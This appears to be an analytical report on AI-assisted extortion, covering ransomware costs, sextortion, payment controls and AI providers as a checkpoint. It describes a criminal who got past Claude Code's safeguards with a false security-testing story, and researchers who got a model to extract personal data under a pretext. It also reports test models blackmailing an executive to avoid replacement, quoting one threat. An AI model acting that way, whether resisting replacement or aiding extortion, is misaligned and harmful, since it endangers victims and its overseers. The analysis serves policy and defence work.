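The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), which describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal did not encrypt any files. Demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although the report's summary mentions some above $500,000.

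| Step | What the model did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones | Set priorities for choosing targets |
| Breaking in | Collected passwords and disguised malicious software | Supplied preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing |
| Choosing data | Decided which files to copy and sorted them for blackmail or resale | No role that Anthropic describes |
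| Setting the sum | Worked out a ransom from the victim's financial records | No role that Anthropic describes |
| Writing the demand | Wrote a different note for each victim | Asked for the notes |

The last column probably understates the criminal's role, because Anthropic does not report how often the criminal changed or rejected the model's output. The criminal also chose the crime and stood to collect the money, so this is AI-assisted extortion rather than blackmail initiated by a model.

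The notes quoted the victim's exact financial figures and number of employees, and made threats based on the regulations in its industry. They set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time. The model also drew up "profit plans" that compared ways of profiting from each theft: blackmailing the organisation, selling its data to other criminals, or extorting the individuals named in the files. Anthropic published simulated examples of these documents, which show the style of the demands but not their actual wording.

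Anthropic does not mention any payment. That is only weak evidence that nobody paid, because the company could see what the criminal asked its model to do but presumably could not see payments to the criminal's Bitcoin wallet. In the third quarter of 2025, 19% of Coveware's clients who faced only data theft paid. If each of the 17 organisations had the same chance of paying, the chance that all of them refused would be about 3%. But victims might be much less likely to pay an unknown criminal with no record of keeping promises. At a payment rate of 5%, the chance that all 17 refused would be 42%. Some of them may also never have received a demand.

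Each note gave its own contact email, but Anthropic does not say who answered the replies, so the case doesn't show that a model negotiated with a victim.

Anthropic's account of what its model did is probably reliable. The company has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, and perhaps in its model appearing capable, but it also admits in the report that a criminal got past its safeguards and used its product against hospitals and emergency services, which a company would not want to invent. The report's claim that one person can now match "an entire cybercriminal team" is a judgement, because nobody knows how many organisations the same person could have attacked without the model.

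### The cost of an attempt

The most obvious saving is labour, which Galinkin's estimate of $7,800 per extorted victim excludes. Conti's payroll, at about $1,830 a month per person, is a rough guide to what labour costs. If a month of the Claude Code user's time was worth the same, labour cost about $108 for each of the 17 victims. A team of ten on Conti's wages would have cost about $1,080 per victim for the same month. On these figures, replacing nine of the ten people saves less than $1,000 per victim, which is useful to a criminal but small compared with Galinkin's $7,800.

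Wages may understate the value of skill, though. Affiliates who can break into a company often keep 80% of the ransom, far more than Conti paid its staff. A model that lets an unskilled person do an affiliate's job would open that income to many more people, which could matter more than any savings for existing gangs.

In Anthropic's second ransomware case, a seller based in Britain entered the business this way, using Claude to write ransomware. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and appeared unable to write the encryption or fix faults without the model. The basic software cost $400, a kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software cost $1,200. Anthropic does not say how many buyers or victims there were.

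Galinkin budgeted $3,000 for ransomware at the top of the market. Using the $800 kit instead, with everything else unchanged, would cut the cost per extorted victim from $7,800 to about $3,700 and the break-even payment rate from 4.6% to 2.2%. If 20% of victims pay, the smallest ransom worth pursuing would fall from $39,000 to about $18,500.

The real saving is likely smaller. These were asking prices, and cheap ransomware may not work well. A buyer who also needed the hiding tool would pay $2,000, only a third less than Galinkin's figure. Many affiliates also pay nothing in advance, because a gang gives them the software in return for a share of each ransom.

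Much lower estimates need more caution. Sandle (2026) writes in *AI-powered ransomware has arrived* that criminals can now launch an attack for less than the price of a coffee. A figure that low can cover little more than the model's running costs, as the $0.70 in *Ransomware 3.0* does.

### Break-ins in 2026

Governments have reported a rapid spread of AI-assisted intrusion since the autumn. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September. The attackers were using agentic frameworks, which are programs that let a model operate hacking tools. Developers had built these frameworks for authorised security tests, but the attackers combined them with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

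The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* suggests that language models have mainly made attacks faster and cheaper. The attackers exploited no new kind of weakness, and the frameworks gave them no tool that a typical hacker lacked. But the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now. The NCSC thought good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

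The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the term an executive order requires the FBI to use for AI.) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts, according to Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026).

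These warnings describe intrusions and don't show how much extortion followed. The FBI describes the use of AI "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration", which ends before any ransom demand. It did not identify the groups responsible. Martin notes that the FBI had earlier linked ARTEX, the best-known framework, to state-sponsored hackers as well as criminals, and spies usually want information instead of a ransom. A count of AI-assisted break-ins would therefore be a poor measure of AI-assisted extortion. It would include espionage, and it would miss cases where a gang breaks in by hand and then has a model write the ransom note, because using a model that way leaves no trace in the victim's network.

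A rise in AI-assisted attacks also doesn't necessarily mean a rise in total attacks, because some criminals may only have switched tools. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that in early November officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws, though they expected a rise. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals.

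These frameworks could not explain most of the record number of ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026, because the NCSC dates the rise it reports from September, the last month of the quarter. Comparitech counted 61% more victims that quarter than a year earlier. If July and August had been normal, September would have needed about 2.8 times its usual number of victims to produce that increase. Beazley Security's reports were already above the previous quarter's level in July. Earlier uses of AI may have contributed, but so did the many new gangs that formed after LockBit and BlackCat collapsed.

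Some AI-assisted break-ins clearly involved extortionists. According to *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026), the gang behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave AI agents stolen passwords and let them work towards full control of victims' networks. In September Anthropic reported that it had disrupted breaches by people affiliated with ShinyHunters, a data-theft group (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (CNN Indonesia, 2026) covers what the security firm Sysdig presented as the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent, though people had prepared it.

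An attack on British schools in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model was involved. Baciu studied the attack for the security company Bitdefender in *3AM Hits European Schools*. An affiliate of the 3AM gang got into one group of schools and then reached others. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes, which would fit a person choosing each step while a model handled the retries.

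The timings are documented, but the model's role is inferred from nine retries and some odd mistakes in the commands. Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's own machine. Baciu could not say which model the attacker used, or whether a person was copying commands and results back and forth by hand.

Bitdefender and Sysdig both sell security products, so they benefit from fear of AI attacks. Baciu's analysis deserves more trust than most because he separates the recorded behaviour from his interpretation and concedes that the attacker used no novel tools. Headline statistics deserve less trust. In CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, "linked" could cover anything from correcting the spelling in an email to running the entire attack. Without a definition, the 84% cannot be used to estimate how much cheaper attacks have become.

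### Choosing the sum

A model can also help an extortionist decide how much to demand. Suppose three victims would pay at most $100,000, $300,000 and $500,000. An attacker who must demand the same amount from all three does best with $300,000, which two of them will pay, for a total of $600,000. An attacker who knows each victim's limit can demand exactly that amount, which raises the total to $900,000 and the payment rate from 67% to 100%.

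Skilled gangs already looked for financial statements and insurance policies before naming a price. In the Claude Code case, a model did this for someone working alone. But the resulting demands, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, were not unusual. The recent median payments reported by Coveware, from $140,000 to $400,000, all fall within that range.

Some gangs now say they have built their own AI systems for extortion. According to *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, a gang called TITAN advertises a tool that sorts stolen documents by sensitivity, picks out the most embarrassing ones and looks for signs of tax evasion. It then calculates the largest ransom the victim can certainly afford. TITAN runs the tool on its own computers, so no AI company can close its account.

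The details come from TITAN, as reported by researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, and both have something to sell. TITAN claims to process up to 700 gigabytes in less than an hour, or at least 194 megabytes a second. If that were all text, a language model would need to read nearly 50 million words or word fragments a second, which would take far more computing power than a gang is likely to own. The tool may discard most files by name or type before a model reads anything, or the claim may be exaggerated.

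The same researchers provide better evidence about another gang, The Gentlemen. A leak from a criminal hosting company exposed chats in which its members discussed using their own models to find valuable files and put the most pressure on victims. The chats were private, so the interest was probably genuine, but discussing a tool does not show that the gang had one that worked. *Ransomware & IA* (Marchive, 2026) also reports that extortionists now use AI to get more value out of stolen data.

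Even with an accurate reading of the victim's accounts, a gang wouldn't know how much to demand. A company with $5 million in the bank and excellent backups can afford a large ransom but has little reason to pay one. The attacker needs to know how much the victim would lose by refusing, and the files may not show whether its backups work or how its customers would react to a leak. If the model's estimate is too high, the victim refuses, unless the attacker is willing to bargain.

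Coveware's median ransom payment shows no clear trend between mid-2025 and the third quarter of 2026. If language models had made demands much more effective across the whole market, the median should have risen. This does not rule out an improvement, because models may also have led gangs to attack smaller victims, which would lower the median.

### Writing the threat

A persuasive enough threat could lead more victims to pay the same ransom. If the share who pay rose from 20% to 25%, an extortionist's income would rise by a quarter. *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026) reports that legal experts have warned of an AI tactic that could push victims into costly mistakes, but this is only a prediction of how victims will behave.

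The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from research outside crime. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. In written conversations, the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points and the AI shifted them by 12.8, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

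Another experiment compared AI with professional canvassers at raising real money for charity, which resembles collecting a ransom more than changing someone's attitude does. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to write and are used to talking to people, but this matters less for extortion because criminals also negotiate mostly in writing.

Skill at raising donations would not carry over directly to ransoms, however. Someone who declines to give to charity loses nothing, so an appeal can succeed by making the gift seem worthwhile. A ransomware victim loses something either way and has to weigh the ransom against the losses from refusing. A well-written message can make those losses seem larger, but it can't make them larger by damaging the victim's backups, and the victim often knows more about its own position than the criminal does.

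A victim also has more reason than a charity donor to suspect a lie, because it is dealing with someone who has just robbed it. A model can write a more fluent promise to delete the stolen files than a person can, but it can't prove that the thief will delete them. Threatening to tell a regulator, as the simulated notes in Anthropic's report do, doesn't help much either if the law already requires the victim to report the breach.

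The decision is also rarely up to one person. A company may consult its executives, lawyers and insurer, and a professional negotiator who has seen many similar threats. It can refuse to talk at all, as most victims of Clop's Oracle campaign did, leaving no conversation in which the model could persuade anyone.

These protections are weakest for private individuals. A patient or donor whose details appear in stolen files may have to decide quickly, alone and without a lawyer, whether to pay a sum they can afford. Those conditions are closer to the donation experiment. The Claude Code user's "profit plans" included extorting individuals, and a model could write to thousands of them separately at little cost.

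Researchers can't ethically threaten people to test whether ransom notes written by a model get more victims to pay, but criminals' own records could help. If one gang's leaked archive contained notes written by people and by a model, sent to similar victims with similar demands, the difference in payment rates would show how much the writing affects payment. The comparison would need to include victims who never replied, since the gang's negotiation logs cover only those who did.

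## Do payment controls still deter when a model does the work?

Payment controls still apply when a language model does an extortionist's work, but they deter fewer attacks, because attempts that cost very little can stay profitable even if hardly any victims pay. Tracing should lose the least deterrent effect, since it puts the criminal at personal risk whatever each attempt costs. Payment bans should lose the most, partly because cheap attacks also reach small firms and private individuals, whom the bans don't cover.

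A criminal who uses a model still wants money to spend, so the ransom takes the same route from victim to cash as before. Investigators can still trace it, and exchanges can still freeze it. Where city councils are barred from paying ransoms, the ban applies whether the attacker is a gang or a lone criminal with a model.

### What cheaper attempts do

Suppose the ransom (R) is $400,000, Coveware's median for the third quarter of 2026. If criminals lose 20% of it (f) while cashing out, the top of the likely range, they keep $320,000. An attempt that costs $10,000 then breaks even if 3.1% of victims pay. One that costs $100 breaks even if 0.03% pay, or about one victim in 3,200.

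Both costs are illustrative, because nobody has measured the full cost of an AI-assisted attempt. The first is a little above Galinkin's $7,800, and the second assumes the criminal pays for almost nothing except model time.

A criminal who buys access to the victim's network can't get the cost down to $100, even by using a model. The average price of access was $439 in 2026, according to The Record, and adding that to the $100 gives $539. If the model breaks in by itself, the criminal doesn't pay for access, but the cost of failed break-ins then counts towards c.

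| Cost per attempt (illustrative) | Break-even payment rate, $400,000 ransom | Break-even payment rate, $20,000 ransom |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3.1% | 62.5% |
| $539, including bought access | 0.17% | 3.4% |
| $100 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Against large victims, payment controls are unlikely to make cheap attempts unprofitable. If 20% of victims pay $400,000, a $10,000 attempt loses money once criminals lose 87.5% of each ransom, or once a ban stops 84% of the victims who would have paid from paying. For a $539 attempt, both thresholds are above 99%. As the cost of an attempt approaches zero, payment controls work like a tax on profits, which reduces what the criminal earns but still leaves a profit at any rate below 100%.

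Small firms are different because a lower payment rate could prevent many attacks on them. A $539 attempt on a firm that might pay $20,000 has about the same break-even payment rate as a $10,000 attempt on a large company. If 5% of such small firms pay, the criminal earns an average of $261 per attempt. Halving the payment rate would turn that into an average loss of $139. However, Britain's planned ban would leave most private companies free to pay.

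GuidePoint expects more of these attacks. According to Hinton, it warns that AI agents are removing the protection organisations had when they were too small or obscure to be worth a human attacker's time. It cites a campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of agents against servers running PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker broke into at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds of starting and reached 395 in all. Hinton mentions no ransom demands, but if there had been any, a single $400,000 payment would have covered costs of up to $810 for each of the 395 organisations.

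The price of access is unlikely to deter criminals from attacking larger victims. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025, less than 2% of the total it counted in ransoms. It warns that AI is helping brokers produce access on an industrial scale, which could push the price down further.

A criminal's time still has some value, even if the model is cheap. Someone who makes $261 an attempt and attacks 17 small firms a month earns about $4,400, more than twice the average wage on Conti's payroll. Cutting that income might persuade some people to do something else, even if each attempt still made a profit. But a criminal with a model can respond by attacking more firms, which takes much less extra work than it used to.

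### Blackmail by bulk email

The closest precedent for cheap automated extortion is a wave of blackmail emails that began in 2018. The sender claimed to have hacked the recipient's computer and obtained compromising pictures or videos, and threatened to send them to the recipient's contacts unless paid in Bitcoin. The sender was bluffing, so they didn't need to break into anything.

*Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) examined 4.34 million of these emails. A security company's spam filter collected them between October 2018 and February 2019 by looking for messages that mentioned Bitcoin and came from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The spammers kept changing their wording to get past filters, but they had to keep the payment instructions at the end clear. The researchers therefore grouped emails by their last 50 words, then read a sample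 from each group to decide whether it was blackmail. They found 35 separate campaigns.

The emails contained 12,533 Bitcoin addresses, of which only 245 had received money. The researchers used address clustering to expand the set of payment addresses to 485, excluding two very large clusters that probably belonged to exchanges or similar businesses. They then removed transfers between the spammers' own addresses and kept only payments close to the sums demanded.

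That left 2,346 payments worth $1.35 million over 11 months, or 2,252 payments worth $1.30 million under a stricter filter. The average payment was about $577. These totals are probably too low, because they miss any address that appeared only in emails outside the sample. The email filter had blocked every message in the sample, so the payments must have come from people who received other copies.

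Paquet-Clouston and colleagues put the cost of sending the emails at $110,000, based on an earlier estimate that a botnet able to send 100 million emails a month rents for $10,000. On that assumption, payments could have fallen by more than 90% before the spammers lost money. Each email would have cost a hundredth of a cent, and the spammers would have covered their costs if one recipient in 5.8 million paid.

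The profit estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how many emails the spammers sent. An earlier study of spam for medicines found one sale for every 12.5 million emails. If blackmail had worked no better, the spammers would have spent about $1,250 on emails for every $577 they received. The steady flow of payments suggests that blackmail worked much better, or that the spammers controlled a botnet rather than renting one.

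Payment controls would have done little to make these emails unprofitable, but tracing was more promising. Addresses that the researchers could link to one another received 88% of the money. A single person or group probably controlled them, so one investigation might have covered most of the income. The coins also stayed at the first address for 5.5 days on average, whereas ransomware services usually move theirs within hours. The money was still hard to trace, since only 3.8 of about 282 bitcoins reached, within two steps, an exchange that the researchers could name.

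Spam filters were a better defence, because they stopped the threat before anyone could read it. A model could make filtering harder by writing a different email to every recipient. But filters can also check which computer sent a message and whether it contains a known Bitcoin address, and a model can't disguise either by rewording the text.

The spammers behind the 2018 campaigns demanded an average of $745 in English and $249 in Spanish, but they didn't ask for more when they could quote the recipient's real password. They also reused the same Bitcoin addresses across campaigns, so they had no good way to learn which threats worked. A criminal with a model could improve on this by answering each recipient's questions, adjusting the price and tracking the results.

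An extortionist could also use a model to find a real secret instead of bluffing, though that costs far more. Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could find an executive's affair in the Enron emails, and only one did so reliably. Running it on the mailboxes of all 150 employees would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 a mailbox, or 200,000 times the cost of a spam email, to find one affair. But the price of a given level of ability has dropped quickly. In another of their tests, a newer model found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of its launch price. If the price of the mailbox search fell a hundredfold, finding the affair would cost $30, and blackmail over an ordinary person's secret could become profitable.

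DeadBolt, ransomware that attacked storage devices, shows how much automated extortion can earn when the damage is real. Its operators demanded about $1,100 from each victim, and Gomez and colleagues estimate that 0.7% paid. If cashing out loses 20%, that is about $6 per infected device. DeadBolt could still make money because it broke in through flaws that many devices shared, but it would have lost money if its operators had bought access to each victim for $439.

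Bulk blackmail has so far brought in much less than ransomware. Gomez and colleagues applied one method to public lists of addresses and found $1.5 million in sextortion payments and $115.5 million in ransomware payments. Both figures are large undercounts, and the sextortion addresses came from a single study, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger.

### Private victims

Sextortion means threatening to share someone's sexual images unless they pay or meet some other demand. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, counts more than 75,000 sextortion submissions in 2025. The losses are small by ransomware standards.

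| Age of the person complaining | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

These averages include people who paid nothing, so a typical payment was larger. They also don't measure the worst harm. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the American hotline for reports of child exploitation, knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who killed themselves after financial sextortion, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

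It is hard to tell how fast financial sextortion is growing. NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of it in 2025, up from about 36,000 in 2024. Part of the rise may be due to better reporting, because most reports come from online platforms, and a 2024 law began requiring platforms to report the wider category that includes sextortion. Complaints to the FBI about extortion of all kinds rose by only 3% in 2025, and the losses fell by 14% to $122.5 million.

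Other countries' counts also depend on who knows where to report. Britain's Report Remove service, which helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 394 reports involving blackmail in 2025, according to CARE's *Children report record numbers of online sextortion attempts* (2026). Australia's online safety regulator received more than 3,300 sextortion reports from people of all ages, according to The Daily Aus' *Men made 86% of sextortion reports to eSafety in 2025*.

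AI can now produce the images too. A blackmailer who can make a fake nude from an ordinary photo doesn't need to trick the victim into sending a real one, so an attempt takes less work and almost anyone with a picture online can become a target. In a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, about one in five had experienced sextortion, and 13% of those victims said the blackmailer had used an AI-generated nude, according to Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025* (2025). (Thorn is a charity that builds technology to protect children.)

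The 13% is only about 30 people, and many of them may not have faced a demand for money, since only 22% of all the victims did. Others faced demands for more images or for a relationship, often from someone they knew.

Only 1,764 (2%) of the extortion complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $2.9 million. This is probably an undercount, because victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the messages. NCMEC's much larger figure of 1.5 million reports involving generative AI doesn't show how common AI-enabled extortion is. More than 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in AI training data, and the rest cover many crimes besides extortion.

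Payment bans don't cover these victims, because the American state laws and the British plan apply to organisations. Extending them to individuals would mean prosecuting frightened people, many of them children. It would probably also make the crime harder to detect. In Thorn's survey, 16% of victims had never told anyone, and a legal penalty would give victims another reason to keep quiet.

Many private victims also pay without cryptocurrency. Among complainants under 18, gift and prepaid cards made up 31% of the payment methods reported to the FBI, payment apps and similar transfers 20%, and cryptocurrency 10%. Those shares cover every kind of complaint, but studies of sextortion show a similar pattern. Thorn (2024) found that Cash App and gift cards were common in reports to NCMEC, and GASA's *Teen Sextortion Victim Payments* puts gift cards at 25.6%.

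Blockchain tracing is more useful for adult victims. Across all ages, 27% of extortion complaints to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, but those complaints accounted for 52% of the losses. Investigators who look only at blockchains would therefore miss most victims and about half of the money.

Gift card and payment app transactions are easier to control than Bitcoin transactions because a company processes them. A payment app can freeze the account that received the money, and a card issuer may be able to cancel an unspent code. This makes them more like the credit-card system, where pressure on a few banks shut down many sellers of counterfeit software.

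The small sums are the main obstacle, because no police force will spend days on a $115 payment. Payment companies could get round this by grouping complaints by the account that received the money. A hundred small complaints about one account would make a case worth investigating.

Cheap AI makes private individuals more attractive targets, even to criminals who break into organisations. Suppose a criminal buys access to a clinic for $439, steals the records of 5,000 patients, and spends ten cents a patient on having a model write to each one. The total cost is $939. If each patient who gives in pays $500 and the criminal keeps $400, three payments out of 5,000 are enough to make a profit. A ban might stop a public clinic from paying, but it wouldn't stop the patients, so it could encourage criminals to target them instead.

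### Can AI providers act as a checkpoint?

Exchanges see a criminal's money after the crime, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can see the criminal's work while it is happening. Anthropic could describe the 17-victim extortion case of August 2025 in detail because the criminal had used its product. An AI provider could verify customers' identities, monitor their requests, close criminals' accounts and share warnings with other providers.

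Closing a criminal's account has little effect unless the provider does it early. Suppose a replacement account, including a stolen identity, costs $200, and the provider closes each account after the criminal has attacked 17 organisations. That adds about $12 to the cost of each attempt. With a $400,000 ransom, the break-even rate for a $539 attempt would stay at about 0.17%. Closing the account before the criminal has stolen anything would be far more useful, because it could stop the attack.

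The banks that handled card payments for spammers could make a stronger threat than an AI company can, because they could keep some of a seller's revenue when they closed the account. An AI company doesn't hold any of an extortionist's income, so a criminal whose account is closed loses only the account and some time.

Monitoring is difficult because much of an extortionist's work looks like ordinary office work. Honest customers ask models every day to read a company's accounts, summarise its emails or translate a letter. Criminals can also lie about their purpose. Carlini and colleagues wanted a model to find social security numbers in 83,741 scanned pages of government files, so they told it they were removing personal information. It refused on only 1,067 images, and they saw no need to try a more sophisticated trick.

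A provider would do better to look at everything an account does, because few honest customers scan thousands of networks for weaknesses, read a stranger's bank statements and then write a ransom note. But false alarms are a problem when criminals are rare. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an extortionist, and a detector catches 90% of extortionists but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 110 innocent customers for every criminal it caught, so staff would have to check each flagged account before closing it.

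Identity checks have the same weakness at AI companies as at exchanges. The laundering service AudiA6 used stolen or purchased identities to get thousands of accounts past exchanges' checks. A criminal who needs only one or two AI accounts can presumably find stolen identities as well. Checks at AI companies would still create a record that investigators might use, and they would catch careless beginners.

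Sharing warnings is the most promising measure because it can help even after the criminal switches providers. A company that catches its model writing a ransom note may learn the victim's name, the sum demanded and the Bitcoin address for payment. It could warn the victim before the demand arrives and give the address to exchanges and tracing companies before anyone pays, which is notice that investigators rarely get.

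None of this works if the criminal doesn't need the provider. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no company sees the requests or can close the account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers were already using such models, as well as access from illegal resellers.

In 2025, open models could already do some of the reading a blackmailer needs. Carlini and colleagues used one to describe 540 photos from one of their own phones, then had a commercial model summarise the descriptions. The summary included relatives' names and birth dates, the phone owner's travels, and medical details from a scanned invoice. A criminal could also use an open model for the summary, though the results might be worse. The researchers used another open model to search a million random images from the web and found only 12 with sensitive financial information. At about a cent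 an image, the search cost more than $800 for each of the 12, so searching at random was still a poor way to find victims.

Resold access leaves the provider with slightly more control. The provider can see the requests, but they all come from the reseller's account. A small illicit exchange can hide its customers in much the same way, behind one account at a large exchange. If the provider identifies the reseller, it can cut off many criminals at once, but they can then look for another reseller or switch to an open model.

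Criminals should be able to replace a model even faster than they replaced Garantex, whose customers had a new exchange within days. Unlike those customers, an extortionist who loses access to a model has no frozen balance to recover and may need only to connect the same hacking tools to another model.

Criminals need to cash out every ransom, so they have to keep returning to businesses that governments might reach, but they can download a model once and keep using it. No government can recall every copy, and restricting the model's developer later won't stop existing copies from working.

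A checkpoint at AI companies could still make criminals use weaker models. How much that matters depends on how far open models lag behind the best commercial ones. If the gap is a few months, the checkpoint delays criminals' access to each new ability by about that long, which gives defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses using the commercial models. That delay is useful, but it would not keep the cost of an attempt high for long.

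### Which payment control survives best?

Tracing keeps its deterrent effect better than other payment controls when criminals use models, because it deters mainly through the threat of arrest. A lower cost per attempt doesn't reduce the punishment, and a criminal who uses a model to extort more people leaves more payments for investigators to trace. Each payment is another chance for the criminal to make a mistake, such as reusing an address or sending money to an exchange account in their own name.

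Models may also bring in criminals whom police can reach more easily. Most ransomware criminals live in countries that can't or won't prosecute them. If extortion no longer takes much skill or contact with an established gang, more newcomers may live elsewhere, like the seller in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware. But one case is weak evidence of a trend. Investigators will trace a smaller share of payments if small payments multiply faster than they can examine them, or if more victims pay with gift cards.

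A model doesn't directly weaken exchange blocking, because criminals lose the same percentage of a ransom to launderers whether the attack cost $10,000 or $100. Once a model lowers the other costs, these cash-out losses become the largest expense. If 20% of victims pay $400,000 and criminals lose a fifth of each payment, the average loss is $16,000 per attempt, about 30 times the $539 cost of making it. But the losses were too small to make the average attack unprofitable even when the other costs were higher, and there is little reason to expect exchanges to stop a much larger share of the money now.

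Automation could make laundering somewhat harder, because a criminal who collects many more large ransoms needs many more false accounts to move them through. Payments of a few hundred dollars from individuals are easier to launder because they look like ordinary transfers.

AI weakens payment bans more than other payment controls. Bans deter attacks by pushing the share of victims who pay below the share attackers need to break even, and cheap models can lower that break-even share to a small fraction of one percent. Bans also don't cover the small firms and private individuals who become worth attacking as costs fall.

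A targeted ban might still protect the organisations it covers, and models could even strengthen that protection. An attacker could use a model to check, with almost no effort, whether each target is a public body, then skip those that aren't allowed to pay and attack others instead.

This ranking is based on how much of its deterrent effect each control keeps. The order would be different if it were based on how much money each could stop. A ban that covered every organisation and stopped 80% of their ransom payments would cut criminals' income from them by about 80%, much more than launderers' fees and seizures do now. Attacking large companies would still be profitable with such a ban, at $539 an attempt.

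## What if the model makes the threat on its own initiative?

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, AI models threatened an executive to avoid being replaced. Payment controls would not have stopped this attempted blackmail, because the models did not ask for money. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI no longer do this in the same test, but some from Google and DeepSeek still do. If an AI agent did extort money for itself, investigators could trace the payment, but they could arrest only a person. A rule of never giving in could apply to any demand, but it is unclear whether such a rule would deter a model.

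### The tests of 2025

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an agent that read all the email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and could send messages without approval. In the main test, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that its new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, would replace Alex that day with a system that shared this outlook. They also revealed that Johnson was having an extramarital affair.

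Although nobody told the models to threaten anyone, 12 of the 16 blackmailed Johnson in more than half of their 100 runs through the scenario. The other four did so in 15% or fewer. Claude Opus 4 had one of the two highest rates, at 96%. In an earlier version of the test, it wrote to the executive: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

Anthropic then changed the scenario to find out what prompted the threats. When the replacement had the same goals as Alex, Opus 4 still blackmailed Johnson in 86% of runs, but the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 80% to zero. No model blackmailed him when it had access to his secret but the emails contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

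### Was the test too contrived?

The scenario left the models very few other options. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted it to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that anyone who took over Johnson's job would make the same decision. The emails also mentioned the affair and the replacement close together, which may have suggested using the affair to prevent the replacement. Anthropic acknowledges all this and says real deployments usually offer better alternatives.

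Anthropic's main reply is that the models may behave worse outside a test. In another 500 runs, it asked Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. Opus 4 said it was real in 21.4% of runs and a test in 64.8%, and gave no answer in the rest. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. If the model had only been playing along with the researchers, it should have blackmailed him more often when it thought it was being tested.

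This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic did not control which runs the model classified as real. The model may have been more likely to treat the situation as real when its reasoning was already leading to blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. A better experiment would vary how realistic the scenario is and compare the blackmail rates.

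Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the 96% figure about how often models would blackmail people in ordinary offices. But the tests showed that models could choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it, and a model might need only one realistic opportunity to cause serious harm.

### Models of 2026

The 2025 rates are out of date for some developers. *From 8B to Frontier*, a follow-up from May 2026, tested 22 models on Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

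| Developer | Model in Anthropic's 2025 test | Blackmail rate | Model in the 2026 follow-up | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 80% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% |

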